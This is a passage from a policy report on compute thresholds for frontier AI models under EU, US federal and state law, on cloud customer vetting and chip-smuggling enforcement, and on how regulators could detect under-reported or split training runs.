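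A provider above the threshold may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The drafters seem to have expected weak arguments. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Existing safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, and the Commission can withdraw an exemption that was based on misleading information.

### Below the threshold, and the price of a false figure

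A model below the 10²⁵ threshold can still face the extra duties. The compute figure only creates a presumption, and the underlying test is whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects that standard to rise over time. It can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientists. It can consider factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users.

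Lawful splitting can delay the duties, because if the Commission designates a model that was really below the threshold, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider. If the provider should have notified the Commission and did not, for example because it hid a total, the duties date back to when the model met the condition. The provider has then been in breach since that date, and the Commission can also fine it.

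Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes and have a model recalled from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to misleading answers to a request for information. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

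The AI Office, which does this work within the Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025. They also handle research funding and promote the use of AI, so the number available to examine a developer's compute records is much smaller. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly about delaying the duties on high-risk AI systems. It did not change the 10²⁵ presumption, the two-week deadline or these fines.

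### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's 2023 order set a separate threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. This threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one of 10²⁶. Having two thresholds dealt with small but dangerous models better than a single threshold could, but the word "primarily" left room for argument about how much other data would take a model out of the category.

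The order did not specify whether companies should add up the compute from related runs, later fine-tuning or affiliates' work. It left the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions, and companies counted their own compute. A developer that read "model" narrowly might have had a defensible case for reporting nothing.

The separate trigger for computing clusters made up for some of this, because describing one project as several does not change the capacity of the machines a company owns. But the order limited the trigger to machines in a single data centre, connected by a fast network, so it did not cover capacity spread over several sites. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that dropped the single-site condition and applied to machines that were networked together. Officials had apparently noticed the gap within a year, but the rule was still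 a proposal when President Trump revoked the order.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that punishes wilfully withholding required information with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Knowingly lying to the federal government is a separate crime, with a sentence of up to five years. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the risk of prison could matter a great deal to the person who signs the report.

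### California and New York

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. As in the EU, splitting training into stages therefore does not lower the total. Developers must also count compute they intend to use, so the law can apply before training ends. But the definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about a model's total.

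The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates (companies under common control), exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer therefore cannot escape these duties by moving its models into one subsidiary and its sales into another. However, the law does not as clearly require combining the compute that affiliates use on separate models.

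New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. The final text is closer to California's. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and uses the same $500 million revenue test, again including affiliates. A distilled model would then count only if its own training exceeded that compute threshold. This looks like a step backwards, since the legislature had already written a clause to close this likely gap.

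Large developers must register with New York, but Bot Mutiny notes that the state has not named any company the law covers. Companies must decide for themselves whether they qualify, as they did under the earlier New York rule that ended in "widespread null compliance". In November 2026, however, the state's attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce the new law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Officials can also check the list of registered companies and ask why a well-known developer is missing.

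California's law sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risks and about a large developer's compliance with its own safety plan, but it does not require developers to report their compute totals. A company that undercounts its compute is therefore punishable mainly for the duties it then fails to carry out. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

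| Rule | Compute line | What companies add together | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵, as a presumption | All training stages, private synthetic data, merged models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Not specified | $10,000 or one year in prison; up to five years for lying |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original run and later modifications; affiliates' revenue | $1 million per violation |
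| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Affiliates' revenue | $1 million, then $3 million |

In all four cases the developer does the counting. The formula from the inspection game shows how much the penalties differ as deterrents. Suppose a developer with a turnover of 10 billion would gain 20 million by hiding a model, and ignore the difference between euros and dollars. With the EU's maximum fine of 300 million, a 6 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. With the American fines, the chance has to be 95 per cent for a penalty of 1 million and 87 per cent for 3 million. Prosecutors may be able to count several violations, and a scandal would also hurt the developer, but the American fines would do little by themselves to deter a large company.

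Both states may soon attach heavier duties to these definitions, which would give developers more reason to stay outside them. A proposed second RAISE Act would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). California's government has recommended mandatory outside testing and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. Some of California's proposed standards would apply to all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would partly offset the incentive, because a company would avoid fewer duties by staying below the threshold.

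### A taxonomy of avoidance

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines the AI Act for "avoision", a term lawyers sometimes use for conduct on the border between avoidance and evasion, as a security tester examines software for weaknesses. Its taxonomy includes only behaviour that obeys the letter of the law, defeats its intent and saves the company money, so it excludes reporting a false compute figure.

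The paper sorts avoidance by how much of the law a company tries to escape. Some companies may try to stay outside its scope entirely, for example by keeping a product at a distance from the EU market. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. The Commission's guidelines, published a month after the paper, limit one version of this. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company brings the model there inside a product, the second company becomes the provider.

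Other companies may claim an exemption. Yew and colleagues cite Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. They also cite American companies that invoked an "experimental use" exception to patent law for profitable activities and lost in court. The AI Act has exemptions for research and for open-source models, and the guidelines interpret the open-source exemption strictly. A company loses that exemption if it bans commercial use, for instance, or if users can reach the model only on a website that shows advertisements. Models with systemic risk cannot use the open-source exemption.

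A company that accepts that the law applies to it may still try to fall into a category with lighter obligations. Chrysler designed a 2001 model so that American environmental rules would treat it as a light truck instead of a passenger car. An AI developer could similarly split a project to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, or arrange to count as a modifier instead of a provider. On a smaller scale, it could label some of its compute as serving a purpose that is excluded from the compute count.

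Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoision under the AI Act had been documented when they wrote, so their taxonomy lists plausible behaviours, supported by precedents from other industries, and cannot show how common any of them will be. The precedents show that the outcome depends on who interprets the exemption. American judges looked past the "experimental" label, whereas Japan kept hunting for years. The Commission's habit of judging cases individually should help it look past labels as the judges did, though it makes decisions somewhat less predictable.

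### The dispute over compute lines

Some critics think better definitions would not fix compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform larger ones, and techniques applied after training, such as giving a model tools or more time to reason, add capability that the training compute total does not reflect. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

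A moving threshold would stay relevant for longer, but it would weaken one of the main advantages of compute, which is that developers can plan around a fixed number such as 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer cannot know in advance whether its model will be among the top few per cent of those released next year. The EU combines a fixed number with a moving standard of capability, and the Commission can update the number without a new law. In California's slower process, a state agency recommends changes to the definitions each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them.

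Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* defends compute only as a first filter. On that view, flagging a harmless model is a tolerable error, because its developer just has some paperwork to do until a closer look clears it. Missing a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is more serious, because the filter gives nobody a reason to examine it.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests that the American filter already has this problem. Many of them used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by backslashN. These models fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California and New York, even when they are among the most capable of their time. The EU would cover any of them above 10²⁵ operations.

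Another forum user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied to backslashN that "most" is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10²⁶, and the company gave no totals for individual models. The totals may also depend on the counting rules, since private synthetic data could put a model over the threshold under Europe's method but perhaps not under California's. In Kaplan's view, better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress, but compute remained "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This view supports Hooker's point that a fixed threshold for each model is weak, and it also gives regulators a reason to keep tracking the total compute available to a company.

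Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October 2026 that a draft bill with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In November he added that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times more, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

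The comparison with 10²⁷ is weaker than it looks. If some frontier models use less than 10²⁶, a threshold of 10²⁵ is less than ten times below them. The cost argument can be checked by scaling down Heim and colleagues' estimate for 10²⁶, which implies that a run of 10²⁵ would take about 6,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 13 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that is $26 million, far more than a typical small developer could afford. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. If the American duties cost about the same, they would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of the run.

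Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend. If the price of compute halved every two years, the same run would cost about $6.5 million after four years, while the cost of compliance might not fall. Duties such as outside audits could also cost far more than €400,000. A low threshold therefore needs either regular revision or an exemption for small companies.

### Triggers based on the company

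The revenue tests in California and New York essentially exempt small companies. This answers much of Sacks's objection, since a start-up with little revenue avoids the heavier duties however much compute it uses. But the revenue test applies in addition to the compute test, so the heavier duties still don't cover a capable model that took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would mainly regulate the company, using a trigger such as its total spending on AI research and development. Its duties would cover how it manages risk across all its work, including models it uses only internally. Ball, who has worked on AI policy in the White House and later joined OpenAI, had long argued that compute thresholds would not last.

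A company-based trigger removes most of the incentive to split runs or distill a model to reduce its compute total, because the company has the same duties either way. It also relies on better evidence, since accountants and tax authorities already examine revenue, whereas nobody outside a developer routinely examines its training compute. Companies can still divide into separate legal entities, which is why the affiliates clause matters. Partnerships are harder to cover than subsidiaries because two companies that share chips, staff and models may not be under common control.

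Revenue is also a poor guide to what a company can build. A well-funded laboratory with no product can train a frontier model while earning almost nothing. Both states use the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company gets extra time before the threshold applies. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a laboratory earlier, but research spending is easier to relabel than revenue because a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and chips count as AI research.

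California still has to choose which companies the law should cover, among other decisions, as it puts SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). A workable option would be to apply the duties to any company that exceeds either a spending threshold or a compute threshold, with affiliates counted together for both. A developer would then have to keep both figures low to escape the duties, and its spending would appear in accounts that other people already check. The small-company exemption could stay if it were based on investment as well as sales.

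## What enforcement records show about cloud customer checks

Cloud vetting covers a customer's identity, ultimate owner, location, purpose and scale of use. The provider can measure scale of use from its own billing records. To check identity and ownership, it starts with documents from the customer, which it can compare with company registers and bank details. Location is harder to verify because a customer can log in from anywhere and its registered address may be little more than a mailbox. Purpose is the hardest to verify because a provider can see that a customer keeps a thousand chips busy around the clock, but it usually has to rely on the customer to say what the chips are doing.

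### What a provider can do that a chip seller cannot

Heim and Egan (2023) compared renting out chips with selling them in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Commerce Department. After the first sale, a seller cannot control who uses the chip or for what, and cannot switch it off. A cloud provider can keep checking a customer and cut off access at any time.

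Heim and Egan nevertheless opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would send business to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own chips. They preferred identity checks above a high compute threshold and a ban on serving organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. They also wanted providers to report every six months how much computing power each region was renting. A sudden rise in rentals below the threshold could mean that customers were splitting large rentals to avoid the checks.

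Heim and colleagues give cloud providers three jobs besides protecting models from theft. As record keepers, providers store basic data on each customer's use so that investigators can later connect a training run to a real company. As verifiers, they confirm the customer's identity and check its declared compute against their own figures. As enforcers, they refuse or cut off customers that break the rules. Airlines already do all three when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

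An airline that turns a passenger away loses one fare, though, while a single frontier training run can bring a cloud provider tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. If the provider is also the developer, enforcement would mean stopping its own project. This conflict of interest affects some of the three jobs more than others. A provider needs accurate usage records to bill its customers, so it has a reason to keep them regardless of regulation, but it also has a strong reason to hesitate before cutting off a large client. It would make sense for providers to keep the records and for a public authority to decide when to end a customer's access. When the developer is its own provider, even the records need an outside check, but Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither the EU nor the United States had developed a practical way to carry out random inspections.

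### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department proposed the first American rule on vetting AI cloud customers on 29 January 2024. It would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), a report would have contained the customer's name and address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

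A provider could plausibly hold all of this information. But providers would also have had to recognise which models had dangerous capabilities, which they could not learn from a bill for chip-hours. Lu points out that the draft did not explain who would determine this or how.

The proposal rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the later one, Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the basis for the reports on training runs. He left in place the earlier order, from his first term, which concerns customer identification. Lu still described the proposal as a draft in late 2025, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version since. American providers therefore seem to have no general federal duty to identify their foreign AI customers, although sanctions law bars them from serving certain people and organisations.

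### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department's next attempt used export law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had concluded in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could therefore generally rent one in another country. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the new rule considerably narrows this position but does not abandon it.

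A US Commerce Department rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so the public can comment only afterwards. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies.

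The rule's origin is also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the agency that has to interpret the many points the rule leaves undefined did not write it.

The rule classifies customers by where they, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese, so a company cannot avoid the rule by opening a foreign office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control. Indirect access counts too, so providers have to consider their customers' customers. American export law defines "knowledge"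 to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, so it is risky for a provider to avoid asking.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so TPP stays roughly the same across precisions, and a company gains little by quoting its speed at a different one. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips.

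This threshold is low by frontier standards. At the rate Heim and colleagues estimate, 760 H100s would need almost two years to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than 19 years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold is also about 130 times lower than the trigger for computing clusters in Biden's order. Like that trigger, it measures capacity, so a customer cannot avoid it by dividing its work into shorter runs.

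A customer can still split its work across sites. The rule adds together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The law firm advises operators with several sites to assess whether those sites count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power that serves customers from the restricted countries. An operator might do this simply to comply, but the advice shows how quickly a legal definition starts to influence data centre design. The link also has to be between data centres, and Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that a customer could spread its work over several providers, which nobody would notice without combining the providers' records.

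The licence requirement also applies if a data centre installs chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that wants to buy more American chips, but much less on one that already has all it needs.

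BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. The exemption depends entirely on the workload's purpose, which is what a provider is least able to check, and the same chips can train both recommender systems and other models. A customer tempted to mislabel a workload would probably claim this exemption first. BIS could reduce the temptation by requiring evidence, such as proof that the customer's business is large enough to need that much computing power for recommendations.

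### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up somewhere other than their declared destination. In 2023, Heim and Egan noted that Singapore accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also describes Southeast Asian transit points in the American smuggling cases it reviews. This evidence fits the inclusion of the four Southeast Asian countries but does not explain Brazil's.

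Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence but have to file monthly reports instead (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter export rules, which gives the rule some leverage over states as well as companies.

The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover data centres in the United States whose chips never left the country. The 2024 proposal would have covered their operators. A separate January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for licensing certain chip exports to China. One condition is that the recipient run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Under this condition, the United States relies on a company in China to detect other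 companies that American law is meant to keep out.

### Which checks failed

No public case has yet tested the remote-access rule, which is only a few weeks old. Prosecutors had little to pursue in earlier rentals because these were generally lawful, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of some past arrangements. The best available evidence comes from chip smuggling. Chip sellers ask much the same questions as cloud providers about identity, ownership, location and purpose, and some of their customers had strong reasons to lie.

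In the clearest identity failure on record, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had bought under another name. A better identity check would have made little difference, because staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary already knew or had reason to know who the customer was.

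Smugglers can also lie about what the goods are. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which they had exported or tried to export with false shipping papers. EconoTimes also mentions relabelled goods. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider, which owns the chips and knows what they are.

Ownership checks fail when a company looks independent but is acting for someone else. In *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, Dennis (2026) finds shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025. Cloud providers face this problem as directly as chip sellers do, and the headquarters test depends on solving it. Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, is one example. Stan calls it a Singapore company, while Johnson, writing on the same day, calls it Chinese.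 Under the new rule, a provider renting chips to such a company would have to decide which description was right. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, but these reports and the officials' suspicions are much weaker evidence than a conviction.

The largest case concerns the location of hardware. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that prosecutors accused three people in March 2026 of conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they worked for the server maker Super Micro, that the servers were worth at least $2.5 billion, and that the group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. If so, an official visited and still reached the wrong conclusion. This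 is an example of what economic theory calls imperfect inspection, and more visits of the same kind would not have helped much. One inspection in the cases that EconoTimes reviews involved 2,107 servers. At that scale, a count proves very little unless the inspector also compares serial numbers with the manufacturer's records or confirms that the machines work.

Two later cases, both still unproven, also concern servers that allegedly went to China. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the nine included Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the "central figure". In October American officials arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of smuggling more than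 $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

If the Super Micro and Nvidia charges are true, people on the seller's side helped defeat the seller's own controls. Even if they acted against their employers' wishes, a regulator that relies on a company's checks relies on employees who may earn commissions from the customer or take bribes. The exemption for American companies in the five additional countries also looks less safe, since Super Micro is American.

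Purpose hardly appears in these records. The prosecutions are about who received the chips and where they went, and a prosecutor can prove both without knowing what anyone computed with them. The records are therefore weak evidence of how often customers lie about their purpose. The remote-access rule's recommender exemption will make purpose a legal question on a large scale for the first time, and there is almost no enforcement experience to draw on.

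Whether a penalty works also depends on who owns the company. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction. If a smuggler gains 30 per cent of that value, the inspection-game formula gives the detection rate needed to deter smuggling as 0.3 / (0.3 + 2), or about 13 per cent. But a front company may own almost nothing by the time the authorities find it. Unless they can identify the people behind it, the penalty is close to zero and no realistic detection rate is high enough. Prison sentences help only if the courts can reach those people.

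### How cases come to light

Charges rarely reveal what first made investigators suspicious, and prosecutors have good reasons to protect informants. The evidence they present later is more informative. In August 2025, prosecutors in California charged two people whose company had allegedly shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia. Neither the export records nor the bank records would have been conclusive alone. The export records showed where the goods went, and the bank records showed that payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China rather than from the firms that received the goods.

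A cloud provider could similarly compare the company that signs a contract with the one that pays. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have collected the source of payment to allow this kind of comparison. Tax authorities rely heavily on such third-party reports.

Journalists have also played a part, particularly with Megaspeed. The Information has published its own investigation of Nvidia chip sales to China, which it puts at more than $7 billion. Its article *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that finalising the rule could help the department answer its critics. Press attention may therefore have influenced when the rule appeared and which companies officials examined. It is a poor substitute for routine inspection because reporters investigate where they have sources.

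Enforcement records contain only detected cases, so they cannot show how much smuggling there is and can mislead regulators about which methods are common. Suppose smugglers send 100 shipments with false paperwork and 100 through companies with hidden owners, and the authorities catch 20 of the first group and two of the second. The records will contain ten times as many paperwork cases, although both methods were equally common. A regulator that assigned inspectors in proportion to past cases would then neglect the method that smugglers use more successfully.

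A growing number of prosecutions could mean more smuggling, more investigators, or only that cases begun years earlier have reached the courts. Dennis notes that the agency policing the trade has only a fraction of the money involved in it, so many cases may never get past a first suspicion. Random audits of customers who are not under suspicion would give a better estimate of the total number of violations, provided the auditors could recognise a violation. They could draw the sample from the monthly reports from American companies.

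The guilty pleas still establish that buyers used false names and false documents on a large scale, and that some sellers' employees had reason to know about it. They give providers no reason to rely on what a customer writes on a form.

### What providers may lawfully inspect

A provider could learn more about a customer's purpose by examining its code and data, but American law may prevent the government from requiring this. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches. Under the third-party doctrine, courts have generally held that people give up much of this protection for information they hand over to a business. Lu concludes that the doctrine may well cover usage figures, such as the amount of processing power and the length of a training run, but not encrypted content.

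Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. They also offer confidential computing, in which special hardware hides data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. Lu argues that using these tools strengthens a customer's constitutional claim, because the customer has taken active steps to keep its work private. Agreeing to the provider's terms of service might count as consent to a search, but only if the terms are clear and specific enough.

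The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies such as cloud providers. But a court may treat a provider as the government's agent if the provider has no independent reason to monitor its customers. Providers clearly have such a reason to count chip-hours, because they need the figures for billing. Searching training data for signs of a dangerous model would be much harder to justify as ordinary business.

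Lu's other objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Requiring a provider to report routine facts about compute is probably acceptable. Requiring it to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous is more doubtful, since that judgment is an opinion. Lu thinks an order to write software that breaks the provider's own encryption would probably be unconstitutional, because courts can treat computer code as a form of expression.

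Heim and colleagues reply that regulators don't need most of this access. They think providers already have most of the information needed to estimate how much compute a workload used and whether it was training or inference. Heim and Egan likewise argue that controls based on billing data don't require sacrificing privacy. Lu recommends a narrow scheme that protects privacy, which is compatible with this view, so the two sides disagree less than the phrase "encryption backdoors" might suggest.

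The reply works well for scale, fairly well for identity and ownership, and less well for purpose. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers cannot currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to its code and data. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, a law that depends on purpose will either rest on weak evidence or face a constitutional challenge.

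These limits also matter less abroad. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not apply when American agents search a nonresident foreigner's property in another country. The remote-access rule is mainly about foreign customers of foreign data centres. An American developer that rents chips in the United States has a much stronger claim to privacy. Heim and colleagues would extend the checks to such developers at frontier scale, but neither the 2024 proposal nor the November 2026 rule covers them.

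## Whether under-reported or split training runs could be detected

Regulators learn a model's training compute mainly from its developer, which may report too low a total or never report the model at all, so they need a way to check. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considers how they could do this. (Heim and Koessler's paper has the same main title.) Most of the methods proposed for detecting either problem exist only as arguments and calculations, and no regulator appears to have used them on a developer that was trying to conceal its compute use.

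### Two estimates of one total

One estimate comes from the hardware and uses the number of chips, their speed and their running time. The other comes from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula counts only those.

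Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that peak. The hardware estimate is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

If the model has 10¹¹ parameters and the developer trained it on 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens, the other estimate is

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

The two differ by about 2 per cent. The short formula is also fairly accurate for a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

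A developer that wants to understate its total therefore has to make its account of its chips agree with its account of its model. That makes lying harder, but the developer supplies both accounts. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot expose fraudulent reporting by itself, and that a regulator could check the inputs directly only if it, or someone it trusts, had access to the hardware.

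### How large a mismatch should count

Honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, partly because outsiders often have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, so a developer could under-report substantially without failing the test. If the developer in the example left half its chips out of its report, the hardware estimate would fall to 5.2 × 10²⁴, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The model estimate would still be 1.02 × 10²⁵, but honest estimates can differ by that much. Taken literally, the tenfold test would even allow a hardware estimate of 9.5 × 10²⁴ alongside a model estimate of 9 × 10²⁵.

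A regulator could instead ask for an explanation whenever the estimates differ by more than a factor of two, and presume guilt only when the gap is much larger. Cases close to the threshold would stay unresolved either way. Under the Commission's guidelines, estimates should be accurate to within 30 per cent, but this comparison is too imprecise to test that.

The counting rules also make under-reporting harder to detect, because hardware logs cover everything the chips did, including work that the guidelines exclude, such as diagnostics. A developer can claim that any missing operations were excluded work, and a regulator can't disprove this from the logs alone. Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques for much the same reason. The Commission excluded several anyway, so it would help to require developers to label excluded work when they run it, before anyone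 asks about a gap.

### Evidence from outside the developer

Electricity use offers a third estimate. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a server with H100 chips draws about 1 kilowatt per chip in practice, and adds 30 to 110 per cent for cooling. If the chips in the example were H100s, they would have used between 9.4 and 15.1 million kilowatt-hours in 30 days. That range is too wide to settle a close case, and a data centre's bill may also cover other work. But the figure can come from a power company, which has no stake in the answer.

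Cloud bills are a more precise third-party record, but they give only an upper limit on the compute used in a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for something else. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need either foreign cooperation or a way to enforce EU law abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest instead that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers to confirm their figures. Developers with something to hide would not ask, but the Commission could then focus its audits on developers that hadn't asked.

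The Commission could also estimate training compute from a model's test results, since performance tends to rise with compute. This needs no confidential information and could flag a surprisingly strong model that its developer had declared as small or had never declared. It would also flag models from developers that had trained efficiently, so a strong result would justify questioning the developer but would be weak evidence of under-reporting.

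Regulators could look for undeclared models by mapping large clusters and asking the owners what they use them for. Companies often announce their purchases, chip sellers could report large sales, and big data centres are visible in satellite images. Erben and colleagues would reserve more intrusive monitoring for companies already suspected of persistent fraud.

### Joining the parts of a split run

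All of this works best when a run has one owner and one set of records. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider developers that split or disguise their work to avoid a threshold. A developer could run the parts one after another, each continuing from the last, or side by side under different accounts or at different providers, exchanging updates as they go. It could also make training look like inference or like something unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation.

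Their method rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record the size, speed and network traffic of each workload without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers know who their customers are.
- They report large workloads to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months.

Each provider first compares every workload with three limits, for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training. A workload that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be low enough to catch the pieces of a larger run. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

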